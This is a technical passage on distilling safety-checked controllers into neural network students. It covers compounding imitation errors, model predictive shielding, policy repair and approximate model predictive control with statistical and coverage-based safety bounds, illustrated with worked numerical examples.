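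*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates the problem with a student that learns a continuous curve of limited steepness from n exact examples. Its average error can fall to about 1/n, but in the worst case its expected rate of exact matches stays at zero no matter how many examples it receives. Rounding all actions to a grid would make exact matches possible, but it would add a rounding error that can itself grow exponentially over an episode.

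Both the size of each error and the system's response to it matter. Suppose each step multiplies a robot's existing deviation from the teacher's path by a factor λ, and copying errors add another 1 mm. With λ = 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 10 mm, but with λ = 1.05, it reaches about 2.6 metres after 100 steps.

The factor relating copying error to added cost depends partly on how the student responds when it drifts off the teacher's path. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is stable under the student's control, so that deviations die away exponentially, the added cost is at most a constant times the total copying error. This constant does not depend on episode length. But the teacher's recordings may not show the student how to keep the system stable.

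Their main theorem makes assumptions that seem favourable to the student. The system is smooth, deterministic and stable, both on its own and under the teacher's control, and the teacher is also smooth and deterministic. The student learns only from recordings and does not know the dynamics. It must also be what they call simple: its average action depends smoothly on the current state alone, and any randomness it adds has the same distribution in every state. Even so, there are tasks in which the training error shrinks steadily with more data, but the added cost in the worst case is at least proportional to

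1.05ᵀ × training error

until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how sharply the student's actions can vary. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The theorem covers every method that learns a simple student from recordings alone, even one that knows the cost function.

The proof uses two systems, A and B, that look identical in the recordings. In both, the teacher keeps one coordinate of the state at zero, so the student never sees how the teacher would correct a deviation x in that coordinate. Suppose the student copies everything it has seen and answers the deviation with an action kx. For one setting of the construction, the deviation is multiplied at each step by

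- 1.2 + k in system A;
- k − 0.95 in system B.

System A's teacher uses k = −1.2 and system B's uses k = 0.95, and each removes the deviation in one step. The student must choose k without knowing which system it controls. Deviations shrink in system A only if k is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in system B only if k is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value works for both. With the best compromise, k = −0.125, the deviation grows by 7.5% per step in either system and is almost 1,400 times larger after 100 steps.

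A student that did nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would no longer be copying the teacher. In simulations of a system built this way, random actions eventually outperformed every learned policy. The cloned policy's run-time cost rose during training while its error on unseen teacher data fell, so picking the student with the lowest copying error would have been the wrong way to find a safe one.

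This is a worst-case result. Foster and colleagues' simulated walker also has continuous actions, but its clone showed no such growth. The proof also assumes that the student does not know the dynamics. If the dynamics are known, one could in principle consider only students that keep the system stable, although finding one might take too much computation. This matters for distillation because the engineers already have a simulator. The theorem applies if they clone old recordings without using the simulator, but not if they use it to test the student's reactions or to run DAgger. In those cases, they still depend on the simulator responding to deviations as the real system does.

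Many robots, including drones and walking robots, are unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result for systems that are stable only under the teacher's control. For every method that learns from recordings alone, the worst-case error grows like 2ᵀ, up to a ceiling. This holds even if the student has memory or state-dependent randomness. The worst-case system used in the proof needs more state coordinates for longer episodes, for example 43 for 100 steps.

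### Remedies for growing errors

One remedy is action chunking, in which the student predicts several actions at once and carries them all out before looking at the state again. If the system is stable on its own, deviations shrink while it does so, because the student cannot amplify them with a wrong reaction. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, students that used chunks avoided the exponential growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks guarantee stable behaviour if the system is stable without feedback.

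That condition rules out the drone. Chunking can also conflict with the purpose of a runtime check, which is to react when something goes wrong. A robot that chooses an action every 50 milliseconds and commits to chunks of eight would act for 0.4 seconds without using new sensor readings. At 2 metres per second, it would travel 80 cm before it could respond to a person stepping in front of it.

Zhang and colleagues analyse noise injection for systems that need continuous feedback. Engineers disturb some of the teacher's runs with random noise so that the recordings include the teacher's corrections. In the example of systems A and B, a single push along the missing coordinate would show whether the teacher responds with k = −1.2 or k = 0.95. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the teacher stabilises the system and its recordings spread smoothly over enough of the surrounding states, plain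 behaviour cloning with a smooth student keeps errors from growing exponentially, even when the system is unstable on its own.

Noise injection suits simulator-based teachers because engineers can add the disturbances in simulation. Unlike DAgger, it does not require the student to act during training. But the noise has to push the teacher in the same directions as the student's later errors, and large pushes may lead to states where even the teacher cannot keep the system safe.

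Simchowitz and colleagues also show that their main theorem need not hold for more complicated students. In a version with one coordinate and two possible systems, a student that alternates between the two candidate corrections soon applies the right one and removes the deviation. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting value, did better than ordinary cloning in the simulations, though their errors still grew without chunking. These results do not guarantee that such students are safe.

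The harm from small action errors can be bounded directly when the teacher has a built-in tolerance for them or when a control barrier function limits their effect, as later sections explain.

### Rare dangerous states

An average error rate is most misleading when the dangerous states are rare. Suppose a fraction p of the teacher's steps are dangerous, meaning that a wrong action there causes a violation. If the student's average error is e, its error rate on the dangerous steps alone could be as high as

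e / p

or 100%, whichever is lower. With e = 0.001 and p = 0.001, the student could be wrong in every dangerous state and perfect everywhere else, like a student that copies an Atari agent but none of its shield's corrections.

A more careful teacher can make this problem worse by lowering p. The same average error then allows a higher error rate in the dangerous states, which the student can still reach through its own mistakes.

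Testing on ordinary episodes is also inefficient. If one step in 1,000 is dangerous, it takes about 300,000 steps to collect 300 dangerous states. With a simulator that can start from any state, engineers can sample 300 dangerous states directly. If the samples are independent and the student makes no mistakes on them, its error rate on that kind of state is below 1% with 95% confidence. This works only for dangers the engineers can describe and sample.

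Ordinary training also usually gives equal weight to a harmless mistake and a fatal one. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, observe that earlier interactive methods did not use information about the cost of actions, and develop one that does. A simulator-based teacher can often supply this information because it has already simulated the results of several actions.

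However, adding the costs to old recordings may not be enough. Foster and colleagues construct a task in which cost information gives the student a very large advantage, but only if the teacher supplies it in states the student reaches itself. Recordings of the teacher do not provide the same benefit in that task, even with the cost of every alternative action attached.

### Changing the safety check after training

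A policy can also reach unfamiliar states because someone changes the runtime check around it. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, studied policies that end in a safety layer, a runtime check that moves unsafe actions into a safe set. They compared policies trained and run with the layer to policies trained without it and given it only at run time.

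In one driving example, a human driver keeps a constant distance from the car in front. A policy trained without a safety layer occasionally gets closer and briefly enters an unsafe state, but it has learned to return. Adding the layer blocks the unsafe state, and the only remaining move is onto the side strip. The policy has no training data there and stays on the strip for the rest of the episode, where it is safe but no longer drives like the human.

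Geiger and Straehle measure copying error as the difference ε between the policy's and the human's average distributions of states and actions. If the policy trains and runs with the layer, the added cost of imperfect imitation is at most proportional to εT. If the layer is present only at run time, the cost can grow with εT². Their upper limit for that case is

4εT² / ν

times the largest cost of a single step, where ν is the probability of the rarest state that the human visits. The division by ν reflects the same problem as e / p: a small average difference can conceal a large error in a rare state. With ε = 0.00001, ν = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the limit is 400,000 times the largest cost per step, although an episode has only 1,000 steps.

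The difference was much smaller in their experiment, which used about 1,500 recorded trajectories from a motorway. The measured rate of crashing or leaving the road was zero for every policy that ran with the layer. With the better of the two layer designs, the average distance from the human's position after four seconds was 1.68 to 1.70 if the policy had trained with the layer, and 1.72 to 1.78 if it had not. Policies that never had the layer crashed or left the road in 11% to 22% of runs, but their final distances were smaller, at 1.22 to 1.50.

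These theorems concern the quality of imitation, because the layer prevents violations whenever it is present. Removing a runtime check is the reverse case, in which the policy trains with the layer and runs without it. Geiger and Straehle did not test this. If the policy reached unfamiliar states, no layer would stop it from crashing, so the copying error could affect safety as well as driving style.

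## Simulating a backup controller at every step

Model predictive shielding checks where a safe path ends, which the shield for Atari games does not do. It uses a backup policy, a simple controller that can bring the system to safety from certain states. A car's backup policy might brake as hard as possible. The system takes the learned policy's action only if the backup policy could still bring it to safety afterwards.

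*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proposed the method for robots with known dynamics. One example is a walking robot whose learned policy makes it run as fast as it can. The backup policy brings the robot to a halt and keeps it standing. The shield lets the robot run only while the backup policy could still stop it without a fall.

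### The recoverability check

The method uses two sets of states. The safe set contains every state that breaks no constraint. Inside it is an invariant set, where the backup policy can keep the system indefinitely. A parked car is in such a set, as is a drone hovering in place. Let f be the dynamics model and π the learned policy. In each state x, the program does the following:

1. It predicts the next state under the learned action, x′ = f(x, π(x)).
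2. Starting from x′, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches the invariant set without leaving the safe set, x′ is recoverable, and the robot takes the learned action.
4. If the simulation leaves the safe set or runs out of steps, the robot takes the backup policy's action in x.

The program repeats this process at the next step, so the learned policy regains control as soon as one of its actions passes. A running robot may slow down briefly without stopping.

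Each decision needs only one simulated path of about N steps instead of an exhaustive search. If each simulated step takes 0.1 ms (an invented figure), a check with N = 100 takes about 10 ms, which fits into a 50 ms control period. Bastani gives no measured times. He points out that the program can stop a slow simulation at a deadline and treat x′ as unrecoverable. This is safe because it only makes the robot use the backup policy more often.

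### Why the system stays safe

The proof is by induction. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the check accepts the learned action, the next state is recoverable, because that is what the check tests. If the check rejects it, the robot takes the backup action. The backup policy has a safe route from the current state to the invariant set, and the backup action moves the robot one step along it. If the robot is already in the invariant set, the backup policy keeps it there. In every case, the next state is recoverable. The robot starts in the invariant set, so it only visits recoverable states, all of which are safe.

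The proof makes no assumption about the learned policy, which can be any neural network. Much of the backup policy can be learned as well. Bastani uses reinforcement learning to train the part that steers the robot towards the invariant set. If this part performs poorly, the simulations fail more often and the shield rejects more actions, but the robot stays safe.

The other assumptions are strict. The model must be exact and deterministic, and the robot must know its own state and the positions of all obstacles. The invariant set must also be invariant in fact, which is easy to establish for a parked car but harder for a pole balanced on a cart, because the pole falls over without constant correction. Bastani handles such cases with a linear feedback controller and an optimisation method that proves the controller can hold the system inside a region. The method requires polynomial dynamics,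 so he used a polynomial approximation for the cart and pole, and he acknowledges that the guarantee does not strictly hold for such approximations.

Without the check, the first case of the proof no longer holds for a student. Once the student reaches an unrecoverable state, even the backup policy may be unable to prevent a violation.

Bastani tested the shield on a simulated cart that had to move right while keeping its pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. The learned policy had trained on 200-step episodes and was perfectly safe at that length without a shield. Over 1,000 steps, its safety score fell to essentially zero, while the shielded policy remained at 100%. Bastani defines the score as the share of visited states that are safe, but a policy that is safe for its first 200 steps would then score at least 20%, so the figure probably counts whole episodes. In the 200-step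 episodes, the shielded cart travelled less far than the unshielded one. Without the learned part of the backup policy, the shielded cart barely moved because it could never leave the invariant set.

This is a useful warning for anyone testing a student. A test of 200 steps would have found nothing wrong with the unshielded policy.

### Random disturbances

One simulated path is not enough if wind or friction can push the robot off it. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) extends the check to systems with random disturbances of known distribution. The backup policy first plans a reference path to a resting state, then repeatedly solves a small optimisation problem to stay close to that path. The program simulates this many times with random disturbances and, for each time step, fits a box around all the sampled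 deviations from the reference path. The state counts as recoverable if the reference path, widened by these boxes, stays inside the safe set and ends inside the invariant set.

The number of simulated paths M has to satisfy

M ≥ [ n ln(2eM / n) + ln(4 / δ) ] / ε²

where n is the number of state coordinates, e is the base of natural logarithms, ε is the allowed chance that the real deviation falls outside the box at one step, and δ is the chance that the sample was misleading. With n = 4, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, M is about 630,000. If each path has 100 steps of 0.1 ms, one decision takes an hour and three quarters, even before counting the optimisation inside every step.

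Li and Bastani therefore computed the boxes once, from a single starting state, and reused them everywhere. They also estimated the invariant set from samples instead of proving that it was invariant. They say these shortcuts break the theoretical guarantee and the method is still too slow for production systems. They used 1,500 samples, for which the formula gives an ε of about 0.16 with the same n and δ. Summed over just seven steps, the bound on the failure probability would exceed 1 and be useless.

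Even the full method does not guarantee safety indefinitely. Its theorem covers one decision at a time, and every step carries a new chance of an unusually large disturbance. Li and Bastani note that no stronger guarantee is possible under their assumptions.

The measured results were much better than the theory. In three simulated tasks, with 50 scenarios and three random seeds each, the robust shield had a safety probability of 1.0. If the 150 runs per task were independent, the violation rate in each task is below 2% with 95% confidence. In the hardest task, steering a vehicle-like particle around obstacles, the chance of reaching the goal fell by about 20%. The original shield, which simulates a single path without disturbances, was only slightly safer than no shield. The disturbances in these tasks were small, at most 0.01 per step in velocity, so a modest modelling error can defeat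 the original shield's check.

### Planning the recovery

A backup policy that only stops the robot can leave it stuck in front of an obstacle. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) replaces the backup action with a planned one. When the check rejects the learned action, a tree search looks for a short sequence of actions that passes only through recoverable states and earns as much reward as possible. The search uses the learned policy's own estimate of future reward for what comes after the last planned step. The robot takes the first action of the plan, or the ordinary backup action if the search finds no plan. The safety proof still holds because either action leads to a recoverable state.

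Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with an ideal planner and some conditions on the task, the reward lost through recoveries is at most proportional to γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor and n is the number of planned steps. This bound only weakly supports their five-step plans, since γ⁵ is still 0.95 when γ is 0.99, a common value. The experiments are more convincing. On a task with rotating walls, a one-step plan did much worse than a five-step plan, while five and nine steps reached the same final performance.

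The network learns from the planner during training. Each rejected action goes into the training data with a large penalty, and the planner's replacement goes in with the reward it earned. If this worked perfectly, the trained network would never trigger the shield, and engineers could switch it off without changing the behaviour.

In five tasks with a static environment, the trained networks reached zero triggers, as did networks trained with the original shield. But the final test of each network had only 10 episodes, so a network with no triggers in the test could still trigger the shield in up to 26% of episodes, at 95% confidence. In eight tasks with moving obstacles, every network still triggered the shield, on average 21 times per episode with planned recovery and 90 times with the original shield. (These averages are calculated from the results for each task. The paper's text gives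 24.7 and 124.1, which do not match those results.) The worst case with planned recovery was 105 triggers in an episode of at most 500 steps. Not every trigger would have led to a crash, because some other manoeuvre might have saved the robot where the backup policy could not. Still, these networks are clearly not ready to run without the shield, and Banerjee and colleagues did not test them that way.

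Planning took 0.4 seconds on average each time the shield triggered, which is eight control periods for a robot that acts every 50 ms. Banerjee and colleagues ran unoptimised Python on a single core, and they expect a faster programming language and more cores to cut this time substantially. Their method also needs a perfect deterministic model.

A planner can replace the definition of the safe set. Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, accept an action if a planner can find a way back to the previous state in a simulator. They assume that a system can never leave an unsafe state, so a state with a way back must be safe. In a test with about 3 million checks among round obstacles, the method never accepted an unsafe action. It wrongly rejected about 264,000 safe actions with a strict tolerance on how close the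 return had to be, and 28,000 with a looser one. These wrong rejections clustered around the obstacles. A student trained to copy such a shield would therefore get its least reliable labels near the boundary, where its own errors matter most.

### Copying an abrupt switch

The boundary is difficult to copy even when every label is correct. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is

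v² / 2a = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m

The learned policy keeps driving at 10 m/s, and the backup policy brakes fully. If the time steps are very short, the shielded car does not brake until the wall is 10 m away, then brakes fully and stops just in time. A tiny change in distance switches the action from no braking to full braking.

A student that brakes 0.1 seconds late travels one more metre before it starts to slow down, so it needs 11 m to stop. It hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s.

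A student may also brake too gently. Neural networks for continuous control usually produce actions that vary smoothly with the input, so they tend to turn a sudden jump into a ramp. Training with squared error adds to this smoothing. If the student's sensors cannot distinguish 9.8 m from 10.2 m, and both are equally common in the data, the prediction with the smallest squared error is half-braking, which the teacher never does.

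Half-braking is harmless if it starts early enough. Suppose the student's braking depends only on the distance to the wall and rises steadily from zero to full over 2 m:

| Braking starts at | Full braking from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 10 m | Stops 1 m before the wall |
| 11 m | 9 m | Stops at the wall |
| 10 m | 8 m | Hits the wall at 3.2 m/s |

The students in the top and bottom rows have the same squared error if all distances are weighted equally, yet one is safer than the teacher and the other crashes. Ordinary training therefore does not favor the early ramp. This example is a thought experiment, and none of these shielding papers measured the effect in a distilled student.

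Planned recovery could create another kind of jump. When the routes to the left and right of an obstacle are equally good, a planner that uses random sampling may go left in one state and right in an almost identical one, and the average of the two leads straight toward the obstacle.

Engineers could train the student to choose between two modes, "drive" and "brake", which would rule out half-braking but not late braking. They could also make the teacher more cautious before the student learns to copy it. If the teacher brakes at 12 m instead of 10 m, the student can be up to 0.2 seconds late and still stop in time.

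### Training on the interventions

*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to removing a check of this kind. Policy repair starts with a trained network and a safety controller that uses a dynamics model, and retrains the network on the controller's interventions until it no longer needs them. It does not require the network's original training data.

At each step, the program simulates the network's own behaviour for a fixed number of steps. If the simulation is safe, the program uses the network's action. Otherwise, an optimiser searches for later actions that would keep the system safe after the network's action. If it finds none, it looks for an action to replace the network's. This controller gives a weaker guarantee than model predictive shielding because it only requires the system to stay safe until the simulation ends, not to reach an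 invariant set. The optimiser also enforces the safety limits through large penalties, so it may return an action that breaks them slightly.

The simplest version of the repair runs the network and the controller together and records every action the system takes. The network then trains on all the recordings so far, and the process repeats until the controller never intervenes during a batch of runs. This resembles DAgger, except that the controller overrides an unsafe action before it takes effect. If the model is accurate, overriding the action loses little, because a rejected action would lead only to states with no safe continuation.

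The simple repair can make the network worse at its task. Zhou and colleagues prove an upper limit on the performance loss that interventions cause, and this limit grows with the square of the episode length when several interventions per episode are common. Even a perfect copy of the network and controller together would have this loss. Their second version therefore adjusts the recorded trajectories to match what the original network would have done as closely as possible while keeping them safe, then trains on the result.

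The first test of both versions was Mountaincar, a standard task in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The added safety rule required the car to arrive at the top at a speed of no more than 0.02 in the simulator's units. The original network reached the top in 83.8 steps on average but arrived too fast. The simple repair took 89.3 steps. The second version met the speed limit in 84.9 steps, about one more than the original, and needed no interventions in any of the reported runs.

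The other test used CARLA, an open driving simulator. A network had learned to drive at 8 m/s in the middle of its lane. Zhou and colleagues placed a frictionless patch, like a sheet of ice, in a roundabout and required the car to return to its lane within five seconds of leaving it. The safety controller had only a simple approximate model of the car. The simple repair took five rounds of 10 runs each, and the second version took 25 more rounds.

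| Driver | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 |
| Original network | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| Original network with safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Simple repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Second version | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

The original network skidded out of the lane and did not return. Both repaired networks returned without help. The second version also drove faster and stayed closer to the centre than the original network did with the safety controller, probably because it learned from the adjusted trajectories instead of copying the controller's abrupt corrections.

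The network took 0.0003 seconds per action and the optimiser took 0.39 seconds, about 1,300 times as long. The car needed a new command every 0.03 seconds. A simulation can pause while the optimiser runs, but a real car would keep moving for 13 control intervals before it received the command.

### Whether the safety controller can go

Zhou and colleagues present the repair as a way to "reduce or even eliminate" switching between the two controllers, but they do not tell engineers to remove the safety controller afterwards. If it stays, the optimiser runs less often, which lowers the average computation. The program still needs a model at run time to simulate the network at every step, and a single unsafe prediction still causes a delay of 0.39 seconds or more.

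If engineers remove it, no proof guarantees that the network is safe. Zhou and colleagues say only that a network is safe "with high probability" once a batch of runs contains no intervention, and that confidence grows with the number of runs. Their batches were small. Twenty runs without an intervention show, with 95% confidence, that interventions occur in fewer than 14% of runs. With 10 such runs, the limit is 26%.

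Even those figures are optimistic, because the procedure keeps testing until it gets a batch with no interventions. A network that needs an intervention in 10% of its runs has a 35% chance of passing a batch of 10. If five such networks were each tested on one batch, the chance that at least one passed would be 88%. Engineers would need new runs, separate from the ones that ended the training. The share of those new runs with any intervention would then give an upper limit on the added risk of removing the safety controller, by the same argument as for disagreements between a student and its teacher.

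That limit would hold only for the conditions in the test. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ice, the network from the simple repair still steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner edge of its lane. The network from the second version stayed in its lane.

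## Copying a model predictive controller with a margin for error

Policy repair produces a network that has passed its tests but has no safety proof. A student can keep part of its teacher's proof if the teacher would stay safe despite small errors in its actions and the student's errors stay within that margin. Control engineers have developed this idea furthest for model predictive control, a standard method that solves an optimisation problem over a dynamics model before every action.

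### Replanning at every step

At each step, a model predictive controller measures the current state x₀ and searches for a plan, which is a sequence of N actions u₀, u₁, …, u_N₋₁. It predicts the resulting states with the model, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), and looks for the plan with the lowest total cost

V(x_N) + Σₖ ℓ(xₖ, uₖ)

The step cost ℓ usually penalises large actions and distance from a target, and V penalises the final state's distance from that target. The plan must keep every predicted state and action within its limits and end in a terminal set, a small region where a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The program carries out only u₀, then measures the new state and solves the problem again.

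The terminal set serves the same purpose as the invariant set in model predictive shielding. Because every plan ends in this set, a controller that has an exact model and starts with a safe plan can find another at every later step. It can drop the first action of the previous plan and add one action from the terminal controller at the end.

The optimisation is slow because the solver needs many iterations, each with at least one simulation of the whole plan. For linear systems, engineers can solve the problem in advance for all states and store the answer as a set of regions with a simple formula for each. However, *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) points out that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. For nonlinear systems, engineers often train a neural network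 on solved examples instead, an approach called approximate model predictive control.

### A teacher that tolerates errors

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, chose an error size η before training anything. They then designed a teacher that stays safe even if every action is wrong by up to η:

u = π_MPC(x) + d, with |d| ≤ η

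The proof covers every sequence of errors d. If the student's action is within η of the teacher's in every state the student visits, the student is equivalent to the teacher with one such sequence of errors, so the proof covers the student too. A bound based on exact matches would be useless because the student can disagree slightly with the teacher at every step.

The teacher achieves this tolerance by planning within tighter limits than the real ones. For step k of the plan, it shrinks the limits by the fraction

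εₖ = ε (1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r)

Here ε is proportional to η and to how strongly the state responds to an action, and r is the factor by which a suitable feedback controller could shrink a deviation at each step. If r is below 1, the fraction levels off at ε / (1 − r), however long the plan is. Without such feedback, the allowance for errors can grow exponentially along the plan. Hertneck and colleagues calculate that an older method of this type would permit an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ in their example, which no network could achieve.

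The example is a simulated chemical reactor that has to stay near an unstable operating point. Its state is a temperature and a concentration, each of which must remain within 0.2 of its target in scaled units. The action is the coolant flow, between 0 and 2. The teacher plans 180 steps of 0.1 seconds each, with a tolerance of η = 0.0051, or about 0.26% of the coolant range. With ε = 0.0022 and r = 0.9956, the limits shrink by about 27% by the end of the plan, from ±0.2 to ±0.145. This is a large reduction for such a small tolerance, and it means the teacher can no longer handle starting states that would need the full limits. A larger η would make the student easier to train but shrink the working region further.

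Hertneck and colleagues solved the teacher's optimisation problem on a fine grid of states and trained a small network on the resulting 1.6 million examples. The network took 3 milliseconds per decision. The optimiser took 0.71 seconds on average, about seven control periods, which was too slow to control the reactor in real time. The whole process, including testing, took about 500 hours on a four-core PC.

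### How many test runs are enough

A network can fit 1.6 million examples and still exceed the error tolerance η at states between those examples. Hertneck and colleagues therefore tested the student in closed loop, meaning that its own actions determined which states came next. Each run started from a random state and continued until the reactor reached the terminal set. At every step, the program also computed the teacher's action, and a run passed only if the student's action never differed from it by more than η.

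Hoeffding's inequality turns the share of passing runs into a guarantee. If a share m of p independent runs passes, then with confidence 1 − δ,

true pass rate ≥ m − √( ln(2/δ) / 2p )

In the reactor test, 99.87% of 34,980 runs passed. With δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.0087, which gives a lower limit of 99%, so Hertneck and colleagues conclude with 99% confidence that the student is safe in at least 99% of runs. The roughly 45 runs that failed the test may also have been safe, since the proof does not cover errors larger than η.

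A test with no failures needs fewer runs. For a margin of 0.01, the formula above requires 26,492. It guards against errors in both directions, but only an overestimate of safety matters here, so engineers can replace ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ):

ln(1/0.01) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 23,026 runs

When each run either passes or fails, the exact binomial calculation behind the earlier example of 300 test episodes requires far fewer runs. For 99% confidence, it requires 459 passes in a row, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 1%.

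| Pass rate to show, at 99% confidence | Runs by Hoeffding | Runs by exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 23,026 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,302,586 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | about 230 million | 46,050 |

Hoeffding's inequality needs so many runs because it works for any measurement between 0 and 1 and uses the same margin whether the true rate is 50% or 99%. The exact method can also allow for failures, and a test planned to allow one needs 662 runs for the first row.

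The exact method gives a lower limit of about 99.8% on the reactor data, so the evidence is stronger than the published claim. Like policy repair, however, the procedure keeps testing until the network passes. The stated 99% confidence doesn't account for this repeated testing, so some of the extra evidence is needed to make up for it.

The test is also stricter than necessary. The program already simulates every run up to the terminal set, so it could just count the runs that break a limit, without calling the optimiser. The tolerance would still help, because it makes the student much more likely to pass. A student whose errors are well below η also leaves some room for inaccurate valves or motors.

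### What the 99% covers

The bound applies to starting states drawn uniformly from the region where the teacher has a plan. The simulated reactor is deterministic, so each starting state either always passes or always fails. The failing 1% could all lie in one corner of the region, and a plant that started there every morning would never pass the test. If real operation used some starting states up to 10 times as often as the test did, the failure rate could be as high as 10%.

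The bound also assumes that the real reactor behaves like the model and that its sensors are accurate. The test runs end at the terminal set, so the claim relies on the terminal controller taking over there, which is easy to arrange because that controller is a simple formula that needs no simulator.

### Covering the states instead of sampling them

Alsmeier and colleagues replace the random test with an argument about every state. Their argument needs a limit on how quickly each policy's action can change as the state changes. Let L_T be this limit for the teacher and L_S for the student, and let e₀ be the largest difference between their actions on the training data. In a state at distance r from the nearest training example, the student's error is at most

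(L_T + L_S) r + e₀

The teacher's action changes by at most L_T r between the two states, and the student's by at most L_S r. The two actions differ by at most e₀ at the training example. To keep the error within a chosen tolerance, the engineers need training examples close enough together to keep r small everywhere.

Their main example is another simulated reactor, with four concentrations as its state. They allowed an error of 0.05, which is 10% of the input range, and set e₀ to 0.01. With L_T = 3.15 and L_S = 3.5, every state had to be within

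(0.05 − 0.01) / (3.15 + 3.5) ≈ 0.006

of a training example, which took 6.4 million examples. In 100 test runs, the largest error was 0.00086, or 58 times smaller than the tolerance, and no run broke a limit. The average decision time fell from 20.73 ms to 0.59 ms.

The wide gap between the allowed and the actual error suggests that the argument is very conservative, and the number of examples it requires rises steeply with the number of state variables. At the same spacing, a ten-variable system whose variables cover similar ranges would need on the order of 10¹⁸ examples.

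The certificate also depends on the teacher's rate of change, which the paper estimates but does not prove. Alsmeier and colleagues measured it at 10,000 points, so a steeper spot between them could invalidate the bound. The nearest training example must also lie in the same smooth region of the teacher's policy, and they acknowledge that dense coverage does not ensure this. If the teacher switches abruptly between two actions, no smooth network can stay within a small tolerance of it on both sides of the switch.

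This design can tolerate copying errors and outside disturbances together. The teacher tightens its limits enough to cover both, so a noisier system needs more tightening. In a second example, a drone moving vertically, the tolerance was 3 newtons of thrust out of a range of ±30. By the end of a 30-step plan, the tightening had cut the permitted range of heights by 31% and of speeds by 37%. The optimiser took 42 ms on average and usually met the drone's 50 ms control period, but its slowest decision took 214 ms. The network never took more than 2 ms.

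### Checking the student's whole plan

*Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) keeps a short simulation at run time, so the student's error doesn't have to be small everywhere. The student proposes a whole plan of N actions instead of one action, and the program simulates the plan once from the current state. The program adopts the new plan if it respects every limit, ends in the terminal set, and has a cost no higher than that of a stored safe plan. Otherwise, it keeps the stored plan.

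The program then carries out the first action of whichever plan it chose. It removes that action from the plan and adds one from the terminal controller to the end, which gives the next stored plan. The system therefore always has a safe plan, for the same reason an ordinary model predictive controller does. The proof requires an exact model and a safe plan at the start, but it holds for any network, however badly trained. The cost comparison ensures that the system eventually reaches its target.

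Hose and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a two-variable reactor and a ten-variable quadcopter flying near a wall.

| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 0.9 million | 9.6 million |
| Safe runs, network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe runs, with the check | 100% | 100% |
| Steps that used the stored plan | 48.8% | 8.2% |
| Time for the network | 0.001 ms | 0.065 ms |
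| Time for the simulation | 0.082 ms | 0.146 ms |

The quadcopter results are a strong reason not to run such a copy without the check. The network trained for 37 hours on almost 10 million examples and still broke a limit in about 15% of runs. In one, it flew the quadcopter into the wall. With the check, following the stored plan for three steps was enough to avoid the crash. The reactor used its stored plan much more often, but nearly always because the new plan scored worse on the control objective, not because it was unsafe.

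The optimiser took about 0.43 seconds on the reactor and 1.6 seconds on the quadcopter, thousands of times longer than the network and check together. This comparison overstates the network's advantage, because Hose and colleagues started each optimisation from scratch. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) uses a quadcopter task based on theirs and reports an average of 21.6 ms for the optimiser and 0.36 ms for the network with its check. That is a speed-up of about 60 times, on different hardware and with different solver settings.

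With this check, the program doesn't need an optimiser at run time, but it still needs a simulator, and therefore the full current state and an accurate model. The stored plan is particularly sensitive to modelling errors because it was computed for a predicted state. If a gust has pushed the quadcopter away from that state, carrying out the remaining actions may no longer be safe. Hose and colleagues leave such mismatches to future work.

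### Larger systems

Clement and colleagues applied the same kind of check to four simulated systems, the largest of which was a robot arm reaching into a shelf, with seven joints and 14 state variables. Their training program simulated the network's own plans and adjusted the network to reduce their cost and violations, instead of having it copy solved plans. The program used the optimiser only to confirm that each of the 130,000 sampled starting states had a safe plan. Training took at most 1.7 hours on one graphics processor.

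Without the check, the networks broke limits in 0.6% to 7.0% of runs. With it, no run broke a limit, and the program adopted 97.2% to 99.1% of the networks' plans. Complete decisions took 0.32 to 0.46 ms, compared with 12 to 35 ms for the optimiser.

The high adoption rates depended on a looser cost comparison. Under the original rule, the program adopted only 4.4% of the plans for the arm and rejected most of the others because they cost slightly more than the stored plan. Clement and colleagues allow a small excess, up to a fixed fraction of the previous step's cost. This change raised adoption on the arm to 97.1% and preserves the proof that the system reaches its target.

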